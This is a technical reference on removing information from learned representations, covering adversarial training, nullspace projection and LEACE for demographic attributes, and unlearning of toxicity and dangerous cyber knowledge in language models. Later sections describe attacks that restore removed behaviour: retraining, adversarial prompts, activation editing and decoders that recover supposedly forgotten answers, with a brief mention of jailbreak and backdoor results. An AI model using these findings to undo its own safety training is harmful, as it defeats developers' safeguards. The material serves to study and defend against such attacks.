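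To find which tweets still revealed their author's race, Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times and collected the tweets that at least nine of the ten probes classified correctly. The words in these tweets were significantly rarer in the training data than those in tweets that split the probes evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words, which can be strongly associated with one group, received too few updates. This resembles the earlier watermark example, where a clue that appears in few examples goes uncorrected, but they did not measure gradients, so the experiment can't show whether saturation contributed.

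### Does the leak carry over to other data?

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, questioned what the probe had found. A probe uses any correlation that predicts the attribute in its training sample. Some of these, such as the correlation between the phrase "as a mother" and gender, hold nearly everywhere, but others hold only in one collection of texts or arise by accident.

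They repeated the gender and age experiments, trained probes on the original collection of tweets, and tested them on texts from other sources. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| Test texts | Age, no adversary | Age, reversal | Gender, no adversary | Gender, reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.9 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9 | 52.6 |
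| Another set of labelled tweets | – | – | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.3 |

Outside the original collection, most results are close to chance, even without an adversary. The clearest exception is age in blogs after reversal, at 55.1%. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leak was mostly specific to one sample and wouldn't bias the model's decisions on new data. They stress that their results don't show whether adversarial training works well in general.

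This objection is strong for fairness but weaker for privacy, because someone with labelled examples from the new source could train a new probe on them. Barrett and colleagues did not try this, nor did they retest race, where the original leak was largest. Their results are a good reason to test probes on separately collected data, but not to assume that a leak in the original data is harmless.

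### Removing one direction at a time

A linear probe also gives a direction in which the classes differ, so one can remove that direction from the representation without training an adversary. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call their version iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a linear classifier with weights w and then replaces every representation r with

r − (w · r / |w|²) w

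The result always has a score of zero. Take w = (2, −1) and the three examples from the frozen-classifier calculation:

| Representation | Score | After projection | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 | (0.6, 1.2) | 2.68 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.22 |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | (−0.2, −0.4) | 0.89 |

Projection moves every example to the classifier's boundary in one step, so the typical example moves the furthest. With gradient reversal, that example needed about 820 steps. Projection doesn't saturate because the size of the move depends on the score itself, which never goes through a sigmoid.

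*Shielded Representations* (2023) connects the two approaches with a loss of ½(ln p − ln(1 − p))², which is ½m². Its slope with respect to the margin is m, so the gradient grows without limit as an example becomes easier to recognise. For a linear classifier, the gradient with respect to r is (w · r)w, and one gradient step of size 1/|w|² is exactly the projection above. The paper applies the same loss to a probe with hidden layers, whose gradient has a different direction for each example.

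One projection is usually not enough. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed around (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In both classes, the first entry has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 4, and the two vary independently. The best linear classifier gives the less variable entry more weight, so its weights are proportional to (4, 1), and it is 87% accurate. Projection moves the class averages to (−0.18, 0.71) and (0.18, −0.71), and a new classifier is still 65% accurate. INLP would project again, but with only two dimensions this moves every example to (0, 0), which removes all other information too.

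Real representations have more dimensions to spare, but the loss can still be large. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

They also cite a more general criticism. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows in theory and in experiments that INLP needlessly damages useful parts of the representation. The two-dimensional example suggests why. A probe's weights depend on how much each entry varies as well as on where the classes differ, so its direction can include entries that the main task needs. A probe that predicts the attribute well is therefore not a reliable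 guide to what to delete.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) removes only the direction that joins the two class averages. On word representations, this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less. INLP did better on a test of stereotyped associations, but most of its effect appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so removing gender information may not have caused it.

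### Equal averages and the LEACE formula

Removing the direction between the averages works because of a theorem that Belrose and colleagues prove. No linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average representation. (A convex loss is one whose graph never lies above a straight line between two of its points. Cross-entropy is convex in the score.)

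For the first direction, suppose the average representation is the same for every class. A linear classifier's average score over a class depends only on that average representation, so it is also the same for every class. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at this average score. The classifier therefore does no better than if it gave every example that one score. The converse starts from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, where the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is minus the covariance between the representation and the class label. If the class averages differ, this covariance isn't zero, so a small change to the weights can lower the loss.

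Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least on average:

r_new = r − W⁺ P W (r − average r)

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part of the whitened data that is correlated with the labels. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from r.

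With two classes and an overall average of zero, this simplifies to

r_new = r − (w · r / w · d) d

where d is the difference between the class averages and w holds the weights of a linear classifier fitted by least squares. In the example, d is (2, 2) and w is again proportional to (4, 1). Like INLP, LEACE moves every example to the line where the classifier's score is zero, but it moves them parallel to d instead of perpendicular to that line. Both class averages land on (0, 0).

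| Method | Distance between class averages afterwards | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | 1.46 | 2.65 |
| INLP, two rounds | 0, with every example at (0, 0) | 7.0 |
| Projection along the class averages | 0 | 4.5 |
| LEACE | 0 | 3.6 |

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's representations of short biographies, with predicting the person's profession as the main task. Afterward, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than a method that finds a projection through an adversarial game.

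The formula needs only averages and covariances, so it has no classifier that could saturate, no reversal weight to choose, and no adversarial training that could oscillate. But it can't train the feature extractor to produce a better representation for the main task, as adversarial training can in principle.

### What a linear guarantee leaves out

The LEACE guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy. Suppose the representation r is a single number, equal to 0 for every example of class 0, −3 for a quarter of class 1 and +1 for the rest. Both classes have an average of 0, so logistic regression predicts the same probability for every example. But the linear rule "class 1 if r is above 0.5" is right for all of class 0 and three quarters of class 1, which gives an accuracy of 87.5% when the classes are equally common.

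Non-linear information is a bigger gap. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four pretrained image networks' representations of the CelebA photographs, then compared how well different probes could recover an attribute. As in the Higgs boson experiment, the table gives ranking scores, and chance is 0.5.

| Probe after LEACE | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | exactly 0.5 |
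| Linear, on new photographs | 0.538–0.554 |
| With a hidden layer, on new photographs | 0.863–0.903 |

The first result follows from the theorem, so it isn't evidence about new photographs. The second is slightly above chance because averages estimated from one sample don't exactly match those in another. The third shows that a small neural network can still recover most of the information after LEACE.

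This also matters inside a deep network, because later layers are non-linear and can turn the remaining information back into a form a linear classifier can use. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE to every layer. They fit it to the first layer, pass the edited representations to the second, fit it again there, and so on. Fitting all layers on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes what later layers receive.

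Belrose and colleagues used concept scrubbing to remove part-of-speech information from several language models. In the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion weights, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older projection method that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, so much of that method's effect probably came from damage to other information. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that concept scrubbing might not keep a concept out of a network that continues to train, because gradient descent might learn a non-linear code for it. They suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

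#### When the task and the attribute are related

Equalising averages over the whole population can also be the wrong goal. In the biography experiment, LEACE reduced the average gap between the rates at which the profession classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained that classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE gives men and women the same average representation overall, but their averages can still differ within a profession.

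He and his colleagues prove that one can't fix both at once if the attribute is related to the main task and the main task's classes still have different averages. In their chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. If images with and without a tube had the same average within each diagnosis, the overall average for images with a tube would be close to the average for collapsed lungs, and the overall average for images without one would be close to the average for healthy lungs. These overall averages can be equal only if the two diagnoses also have the same average.

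LEACE lowered a linear classifier's ranking score for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Yet a probe that was also given the diagnosis could still tell which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube, though its score fell from 0.870 to 0.771. He and colleagues changed LEACE to equalise the averages within each diagnosis instead. The score for collapsed lungs recovered to 0.865, and the probe's score barely changed, at 0.767. The change is worthwhile only when the two labels are strongly related. It made little difference for most of the 85 CelebA attribute pairs they tested.

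### Projection compared with reversal

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, compared INLP with adversarial training through gradient reversal for predicting the sentiment of tweets and professions from biographies. The hidden attribute was race for the tweets, and gender combined with economic status for the biographies. For each method, they chose the fairest setting that lost at most 5% of accuracy on development data. Their fairness score is 100 minus the typical difference between groups in how often the model recognises a class correctly. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs.

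| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.3 ± 0.5 | 61.2 ± 1.4 | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 55.5 ± 3.0 |
| Reversal, one classifier | 68.1 ± 10.1 | 92.9 ± 4.1 | 77.2 ± 3.0 | 62.0 ± 2.2 |
| Reversal, several different classifiers | 71.9 ± 0.5 | 94.7 ± 1.4 | 78.1 ± 1.4 | 62.6 ± 1.9 |
| INLP | 70.9 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 59.4 |
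| Resampling the training data | 74.2 ± 0.6 | 90.5 ± 1.4 | 80.6 ± 0.6 | 61.8 ± 2.0 |

Reversal was fairer than INLP on average but less accurate, and with one classifier its accuracy on tweets varied by ten points between runs. Using several classifiers, with a penalty that makes them rely on different features, almost eliminated that variation. INLP has only one run, so its variation is unknown. Resampling, which doesn't try to erase anything, had higher averages than INLP in all four columns. Han and colleagues measured the fairness of the predictions and did not train probes, so the table doesn't show which method hides more.

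In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, researchers trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, to summarise hospital notes, and used probes to test whether a patient's recorded race could be recovered from the representation of the last token before the summary. The five groups were equally common, so chance accuracy was 20%.

| Treatment of the last-token representation | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
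|---|---|---|
| No removal | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| INLP, 100 dimensions removed | 21.2% | 21.4% |
| Gradient reversal, best checkpoint | 20.3% | 20.6% |

Reversal has the lowest figures, but the 95% confidence interval for its linear result (18.8% to 21.9%) includes the other two. There was hardly anything to remove from this representation. The advantage of reversal also disappeared with longer training. After 2,000 steps the linear probe reached 22.7%, practically the same as the 23.0% for a model trained without reversal.

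Race was harder to remove from a different representation, the average over all tokens of the prompt. A linear probe on this average identified race about 32% of the time, and reversal on the last token did not change that. When the researchers applied reversal to the average itself, the best result on validation data was 30.8%, compared with 31.6% without it. Recorded gender was even harder to remove. Reversal on the last token lowered a probe's accuracy there from 76.9% to 70.0%, where chance is 50%, but a probe on the average remained 99.5% accurate. The researchers tried projection only on the last token and did not run LEACE, so reversal can't be compared with either method on the average, which leaked most.

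Removing the information before it reaches the network can work better than either method. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* compared reversal with deleting names, pronouns and titles from the biographies in 24,000 artificial CVs. The researchers tested nine ways of turning the text into numbers and trained each scoring model on scores biased against women. They then divided the representation of the less common gender among the model's top 100 candidates by that of the more common one, so 1 means parity.

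| Training | Ratio in the top 100, range over nine text models |
|---|---|
| Original text | 0.24–0.33 |
| Original text with reversal | 0.35–0.70 |
| Text without explicit gender words | 0.67–0.92 |
| Text without explicit gender words, with reversal | 0.64–0.89 |

Deleting the words helped more than reversal did, and adding reversal afterwards didn't consistently improve the results further. A classifier trained on the edited text and the other CV data still identified gender with 75% to 80% accuracy, compared with at least 97% for the original text, so other clues remained. The researchers didn't train a post-hoc probe on the representations after reversal, so we can't tell from the fairer rankings how much information about gender those representations still contained.

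## Erasing unwanted content from language models

A language model trained on web pages can write insults or explain how to break into a computer even when the prompt contains nothing objectionable. To remove these abilities, a developer has to change the model's weights, because deleting words from the input doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

Erasing unwanted content from a trained language model is hard for gradient reversal because the model already represents harmful and harmless text differently. A new classifier can learn to separate them before the reversed gradient has changed the model much. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a classifier with 12.6 million weights on last-layer activations from LLaMA 3.1, whose 8 billion weights they left unchanged. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are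 harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged, was 99% on WildJailbreak but 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. All three are collections of harmful and harmless text.

These scores suggest very different amounts of saturation. Suppose the representations follow two normal distributions with the same spread, as in the earlier calculation on overlapping domains. The error 1 − p at the centre of a class is then about 0.00002 if the best classifier misclassifies 1% of the examples, and about 0.14 if it misclassifies 17%. A typical harmful prompt would send back almost no gradient in the first case and a usable one in the second.

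The classifier's accuracy also depends on which layer it is attached to. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), linear probes for harmfulness were 76% accurate in the shallowest layers and up to 93% accurate in later ones. If the feature extractor removes one signal of harmfulness, the classifier may soon learn to use another. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes removing a probe's direction from the hidden states and training a new probe, which was still highly accurate.

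### Forgetting particular images

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues first tried representation erasure on image classifiers, with a method called SURE (selective unlearning via representation erasure). SURE's choice of data avoids most of the saturation problem.

The two domains are the images to forget and an equal number of unseen images from the same distribution. A two-layer domain classifier, placed behind a reversal layer, takes the representation just before the output layer as its input. Meanwhile, the model keeps training on the remaining images so that it still classifies them correctly. The full loss is

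average label loss on remaining images + λ × (average domain loss on forgotten images + average domain loss on unseen images)

The method does not use the labels of the forgotten images. The aim is to imitate a model retrained from scratch without those images. Such a model would still recognise many of them, as it would many other unseen images.

Both domains contain the same kinds of picture, so the domain classifier can only tell them apart by traces of earlier training, which can be faint. When the forgotten images were a random sample of the training data, attempts to identify them from the model's outputs were largely ineffective against every unlearning method tested. A domain classifier with little to learn from stays near p = 0.5, where the conflict over gradient sizes is mild. With a very small forget set, though, it could memorise the images and become confident anyway.

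The main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each method's accuracy and that of a model retrained without the forgotten images, when those images came from a single class. L1-sparse fine-tunes the model on the remaining images while pushing weights towards zero. SCRUB trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the remaining images and to differ from them on the forgotten ones.

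| Images | SURE | L1-sparse | SCRUB | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining | 0.46 | 0.03 | 1.50 | 7.82 |
| Forgotten | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Test, all classes | 0.34 | 0.62 | 1.26 | 0.40 |
| Test, same class | 0.84 | 2.04 | 1.68 | 2.34 |

SURE is closest to the retrained model in three of the four rows. Each figure comes from the best epoch of a run. If the figures are averaged over the best five epochs instead, SURE still leads in three rows, but SCRUB is slightly closer on test images from the same class. SURE has less of an advantage on a different task, correcting the effect of mislabelled training images, where it and L1-sparse both left 12.25% of the affected images misclassified.

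Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also trained nearest-neighbour classifiers, a kind of post-hoc probe, on the representations after the erasure. Of the methods compared, SURE produced representations on which the probes' accuracy was closest to their accuracy on the retrained model's representations. This is good evidence that reversal can remove traces of training from a representation, although the test had only ten forgotten images. SURE needed more updates than its competitors, especially when the forgotten images came from all classes.

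This doesn't establish what happens with toxic and harmless text, which differ in content, not just in whether the model has seen them before.

### A reversal layer on every token

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues then adapted the idea to language models in REPO (representation erasure-based preference optimisation), the detoxification method from the start of this reference. Its training data consist of 24,576 prompts taken from Wikipedia, each with a harmless and a toxic continuation. The model generated the harmless one by always choosing its most probable next token, and the toxic one while being steered by a toxicity probe. Pairing the continuations this way keeps the classifier from using topic or length to tell them apart. However, a probe can already detect the toxic text, so we should expect a good deal of saturation.

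The classifier receives every token's representation from the model's last block of layers, for both the harmless and the toxic version of a text. The classifier has 16 hidden units, and the reversal layer multiplies the classifier's gradient by −1. The last block is a natural place to attach the classifier because the model's scores for the next token are a linear function of the representation there. If a toxic passage and a harmless one produce the same representation, the model must predict the same next token after both.

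The second loss, which anchors the model to its frozen original on harmless text, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities. This is zero when the two agree exactly. The total is

α × anchor loss + (1 − α) × classifier loss

with α = 0.2 for two sizes of GPT-2 and 0.5 for Gemma 2B. By this formula, erasure has four times the anchor's weight in the GPT-2 models. The appendix instead describes α as the weight on the classifier's loss, which would give erasure only a quarter of the anchor's weight.

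According to the printed formula, the classifier is also applied to the prompt tokens. Their representations are identical in both versions, because a model of this kind computes each token's representation only from that token and the ones before it. The model can therefore learn about toxicity only from the continuations. For the prompt tokens, the classifier's best output is 0.5, and the reversed gradients from the two versions then cancel if the versions are equally long.

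#### Toxicity before and after attacks

The main alternatives to REPO work on the model's outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the harmless continuation relative to the toxic one, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the toxic one. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead pushes the representations of unwanted text towards a random vector. The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic.

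On the paired data, GPT-2 small scored 0.281 before training. REPO reduced this to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO, 0.151 for DPO and 0.153 for RMU. On RealToxicityPrompts, a separate set of prompts designed to provoke toxic answers, REPO reduced the score from 0.51 to 0.21 and NPO reduced it to 0.24. This gap of 0.03 is not large, given that REPO's own results vary by up to about 0.02. In the ablations (tests that change or remove one component at a time), REPO scored 0.102 on the paired data and 0.191 on RealToxicityPrompts.

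The advantage is clearer when someone tries to bring the toxicity back. The next table gives RealToxicityPrompts scores for GPT-2 medium and Gemma 2B, which scored 0.513 and 0.486 before any method was applied.

| | GPT-2: REPO | GPT-2: NPO | GPT-2: DPO | Gemma: REPO | Gemma: NPO | Gemma: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.206 | 0.230 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 0.439 | 0.244 |
| Retraining | 0.294 | 0.377 | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.461 | 0.304 |
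| Adversarial prompts | 0.208 | 0.347 | 0.660 | 0.217 | 0.472 | 0.269 |
| Edited activations | 0.308 | 0.335 | 0.315 | 0.217 | 0.442 | 0.248 |

REPO has the lowest toxicity in every row for both models, and adversarial prompts hardly affect it. But editing the activations nearly eliminates its lead over DPO on GPT-2 medium, and a little retraining undoes part of the erasure in both models. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did not train a post-hoc probe, so it is hard to say whether retraining uncovered information that had survived the erasure or taught it to the model again.

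#### Which parts of REPO matter?

The ablations on GPT-2 small help to explain the result. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, so lower is better.

| Training | Toxicity, paired data | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.512 | 28.0 |
| Cross-entropy on harmless text only | 0.237 | 0.445 | 45.8 |
| SURE-style loss | 0.202 | 0.375 | 34.0 |
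| REPO, linear classifier | 0.136 | 0.240 | 28.3 |
| REPO, two-layer classifier | 0.102 | 0.191 | 28.2 |

The anchor probably accounts for the better perplexity. The harmless continuations already consist of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, so training on them with cross-entropy makes the model overconfident. The KL loss doesn't push the model to change. The last two rows differ only in the classifier, and they support the earlier point that too weak a classifier misses information. The comparison with the SURE-style loss is less informative, because REPO changes the anchor as well as the adversarial loss.

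Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also gave the classifier averages over short segments of text instead of individual tokens. They compared the hidden states of the original and edited models on a sample toxic text. With a classifier on every token, the hidden states changed mainly in the later layers and at the toxic words, and hardly at all at neighbouring words. With averages, the changes spread over many words. They report that averaging also gave a worse trade-off between detoxification and general quality, but they give no figures. The evidence for working token by token is therefore suggestive but limited.

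The largest changes were to toxic words, which seems to conflict with Easley and Farquhar's argument about gradient sizes. If the classifier recognises toxic words with near certainty, those words should receive the smallest reversed gradients and change the least. The classifier may never have become very confident about them, however, and small gradients that always point the same way can add up over ten epochs. The anchor also holds ordinary words in place. A map of the final changes can't show which tokens supplied the gradient, but it does show that a reversal layer can substantially alter the examples that most need changing.

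### Training the classifier and the model in turns

Easley and Farquhar take a different approach with LIRA (latent instruction representation alignment), which changes how a model represents its instructions. The main version trains on pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and it produced the paper's results on jailbreaks and hidden backdoors. Pairs are hard to find when the aim is to remove knowledge, because nobody knows exactly how a model ignorant of the subject would have answered. In this case, they use a classifier instead of pairs.

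Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the language model stays fixed while the classifier learns to distinguish instructions that call for unwanted knowledge from other instructions, until its cross-entropy falls below a threshold. This classifier is far larger than REPO's. For Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, it starts as a copy of 14 of them and takes the output of layer 24 as input.

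In the second phase, the classifier stays fixed and the model takes a single step, which changes only layers 9 to 24. One loss lowers the classifier's output on harmful instructions, and another keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original model's, as in REPO. The classifier then trains again on the new representations, so it can learn to detect any features of harmful instructions that the model's last step left behind or created.

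#### What the alignment loss does to typical examples

Easley and Farquhar define the loss in the second phase as the probability p that the instruction is harmful in their main text, but as the classifier's raw score, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, in their algorithm listing. This difference matters a great deal for typical examples.

The slope of the probability with respect to the score is p(1 − p), while the slope of the raw score is always 1. For a harmful instruction, the score equals the margin, so we can compare these slopes directly with the one from reversal.

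| p | Reversal | Probability | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1 |

If LIRA uses the probability, it treats typical examples almost exactly as reversal does. In the frozen-classifier example, the typical example would need about 830 steps to reach the boundary, slightly more than with reversal, but only 12 steps with the raw score. A classifier trained to a low loss is confident about nearly everything, so the probability version would produce very small gradients. The listing is therefore perhaps the more plausible description.

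Even the raw score gives every example a gradient of the same size. This removes the penalty on typical examples, but it doesn't give them the larger gradient that Easley and Farquhar say these examples need. A loss with flipped labels would fit their argument better than their own method does.

#### Results on unwanted knowledge

They tested the method on two tasks. For WMDP cyber, the model had to lose knowledge useful for cyberattacks but keep general computing knowledge. For TOFU, the model first learned facts about 200 fictional authors and then had to forget 20 of them. The table gives the percentage-point change in multiple-choice accuracy on the unwanted subject and the changes in cross-entropy on written answers. Gradient difference is a baseline that raises the loss on unwanted answers while lowering it on wanted ones.

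| Task and model | Method | Accuracy, unwanted | Loss, unwanted | Loss, wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, Gemma 2 9B | LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 |
| | Gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 |
| | RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| WMDP, LLaMA 3.1 8B | LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | 0.0 |
| | Gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| | RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| TOFU, Gemma 2 9B | LIRA | −19.8 | +5.3 | 0.0 |
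| | Gradient difference | −1.3 | +29.8 | +4.6 |
| | RMU | −21.6 | +2.4 | 0.0 |

LIRA did well on all three measures, with no visible damage to the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. RMU lowered accuracy slightly more on Gemma, but it often left the model giving nonsense answers on unwanted subjects. LIRA's drop in accuracy is partly due to the stopping rule, which ended training on Gemma once accuracy fell below 38% on WMDP or 18% on TOFU. The WMDP target was sensible. Easley and Farquhar judged that about one question in six tests harmless knowledge, so a model that had forgotten only the dangerous part should score between roughly 30% and 37%.

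They acknowledge that the model may still have the knowledge but be unable to express it. In their plot of the representations after training, unwanted and ordinary instructions overlap almost completely, but the plot shows only the direction that separated the two groups before training. Training a new classifier afterwards could test other directions, but they did not do this.

That test is worth running because a low multiple-choice score is weak evidence of erasure, including for LIRA. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained new decoders to reproduce supposedly forgotten answers from a model's hidden layers. On the biology part of WMDP, RMU scored lower on multiple-choice questions than two output-based methods (31.2% against 41.6% and 42.5%), and earlier work with linear probes had also suggested that it hid the knowledge well. Yet the new decoders recovered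 more from RMU than from those two methods.

### Is it the phases or the loss?

Easley and Farquhar found that a reversal layer worked less well than their phased procedure, but they give no numbers, and the two procedures differ in timing and loss. Their appendix also doesn't describe the classifier, the reversal weight or how they tuned the version with reversal.

The procedures may also differ in which examples they change. LIRA pushes only the harmful instructions towards the harmless ones, whereas an ordinary reversal layer also pushes the harmless instructions towards the harmful ones.

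REPO shows that gradient reversal can work on language models, at least for toxicity. This is compatible with Easley and Farquhar's experience because the two settings have little in common. REPO's classifier has 16 hidden units and takes one token's representation at a time, so it is less likely to make near-certain predictions than Easley and Farquhar's, which has 14 layers and processes the whole instruction. Putting a reversal layer behind the larger classifier could easily produce the vanishing gradients that REPO seems to have avoided.

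The timing of training and the choice of loss also depend on each other. Training a classifier until its loss is low makes it saturate, so combining separate training phases with ordinary gradient reversal might work worse than either method alone. A loss whose gradient stays constant in size, such as the Wasserstein critic's, avoids this problem and can make use of a fully trained classifier.

Probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), a newer method proposed by Reisizadeh and colleagues, comes close to that untested combination. It attaches decoders to four of the model's hidden layers. As defined, the method fully optimises these decoders to predict the unwanted text, then trains the model to raise their loss. This is the objective of a reversal layer, but with a strong adversary. The paper does not state how close the decoders get to that optimum in practice.

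They added this loss to NPO, so NPO alone is a fairly direct baseline. On news articles, PARS and NPO both reduced word-for-word recall to below 1, from 56.3 for the original model. After an attempt to retrain the forgotten text, recall rose to 26.8 with PARS and 41.5 with NPO. On TOFU, PARS had a lower score for correct answers at first (13.0 against 18.6), but both ended at 20.4 after retraining. (The paper's introduction claims perfect forgetting on TOFU, which these figures don't support.)

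So a reversal-type loss against a well-trained adversary sometimes helps. PARS is consistent with the argument about gradient sizes, because its decoders choose each token from thousands of possibilities and many of their predictions are probably uncertain. The tokens they predict with near certainty still produce the least gradient, even though those tokens reveal the most.

#### An experiment that would separate them

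An experiment to isolate the effect of gradient size would keep the model, data, classifier, layer and anchor the same and vary only the timing (joint training or LIRA's phases) and the feature extractor's loss (ordinary reversal, the raw score or flipped labels). On typical examples, these losses give gradients of size close to 0, exactly 1 and close to 1, respectively. Only flipped labels give larger gradients on typical examples than on ambiguous ones. Every version should apply its loss to the same examples, preferably only the harmful ones.

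The average length of the gradient would also have to match. Otherwise, one loss might perform better only because its gradients are larger overall, which a larger λ could achieve with ordinary reversal. One could rescale the adversarial gradients in each batch to the same average length before adding the anchor's gradient. The losses would then differ only in the relative sizes of the gradients they give different examples. If the classifier gives almost every example the same p, this rescaling should make the three losses behave nearly alike.

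The researchers would record p and the gradient for each example during training, then train a post-hoc probe on new text. At the same level of damage to ordinary text, they should report the probe's accuracy separately for examples that were initially easy to recognise and for ambiguous ones. If Easley and Farquhar are right about gradient sizes, flipped labels should beat reversal under both timings, mainly on the easily recognised examples. The gap should also be wider on data like WildJailbreak, where a classifier is almost always right, than on data like BeaverTails. If the benefit comes from keeping the classifier up to date, the phases should also help with the raw score and flipped labels, and the choice of loss should matter much less.
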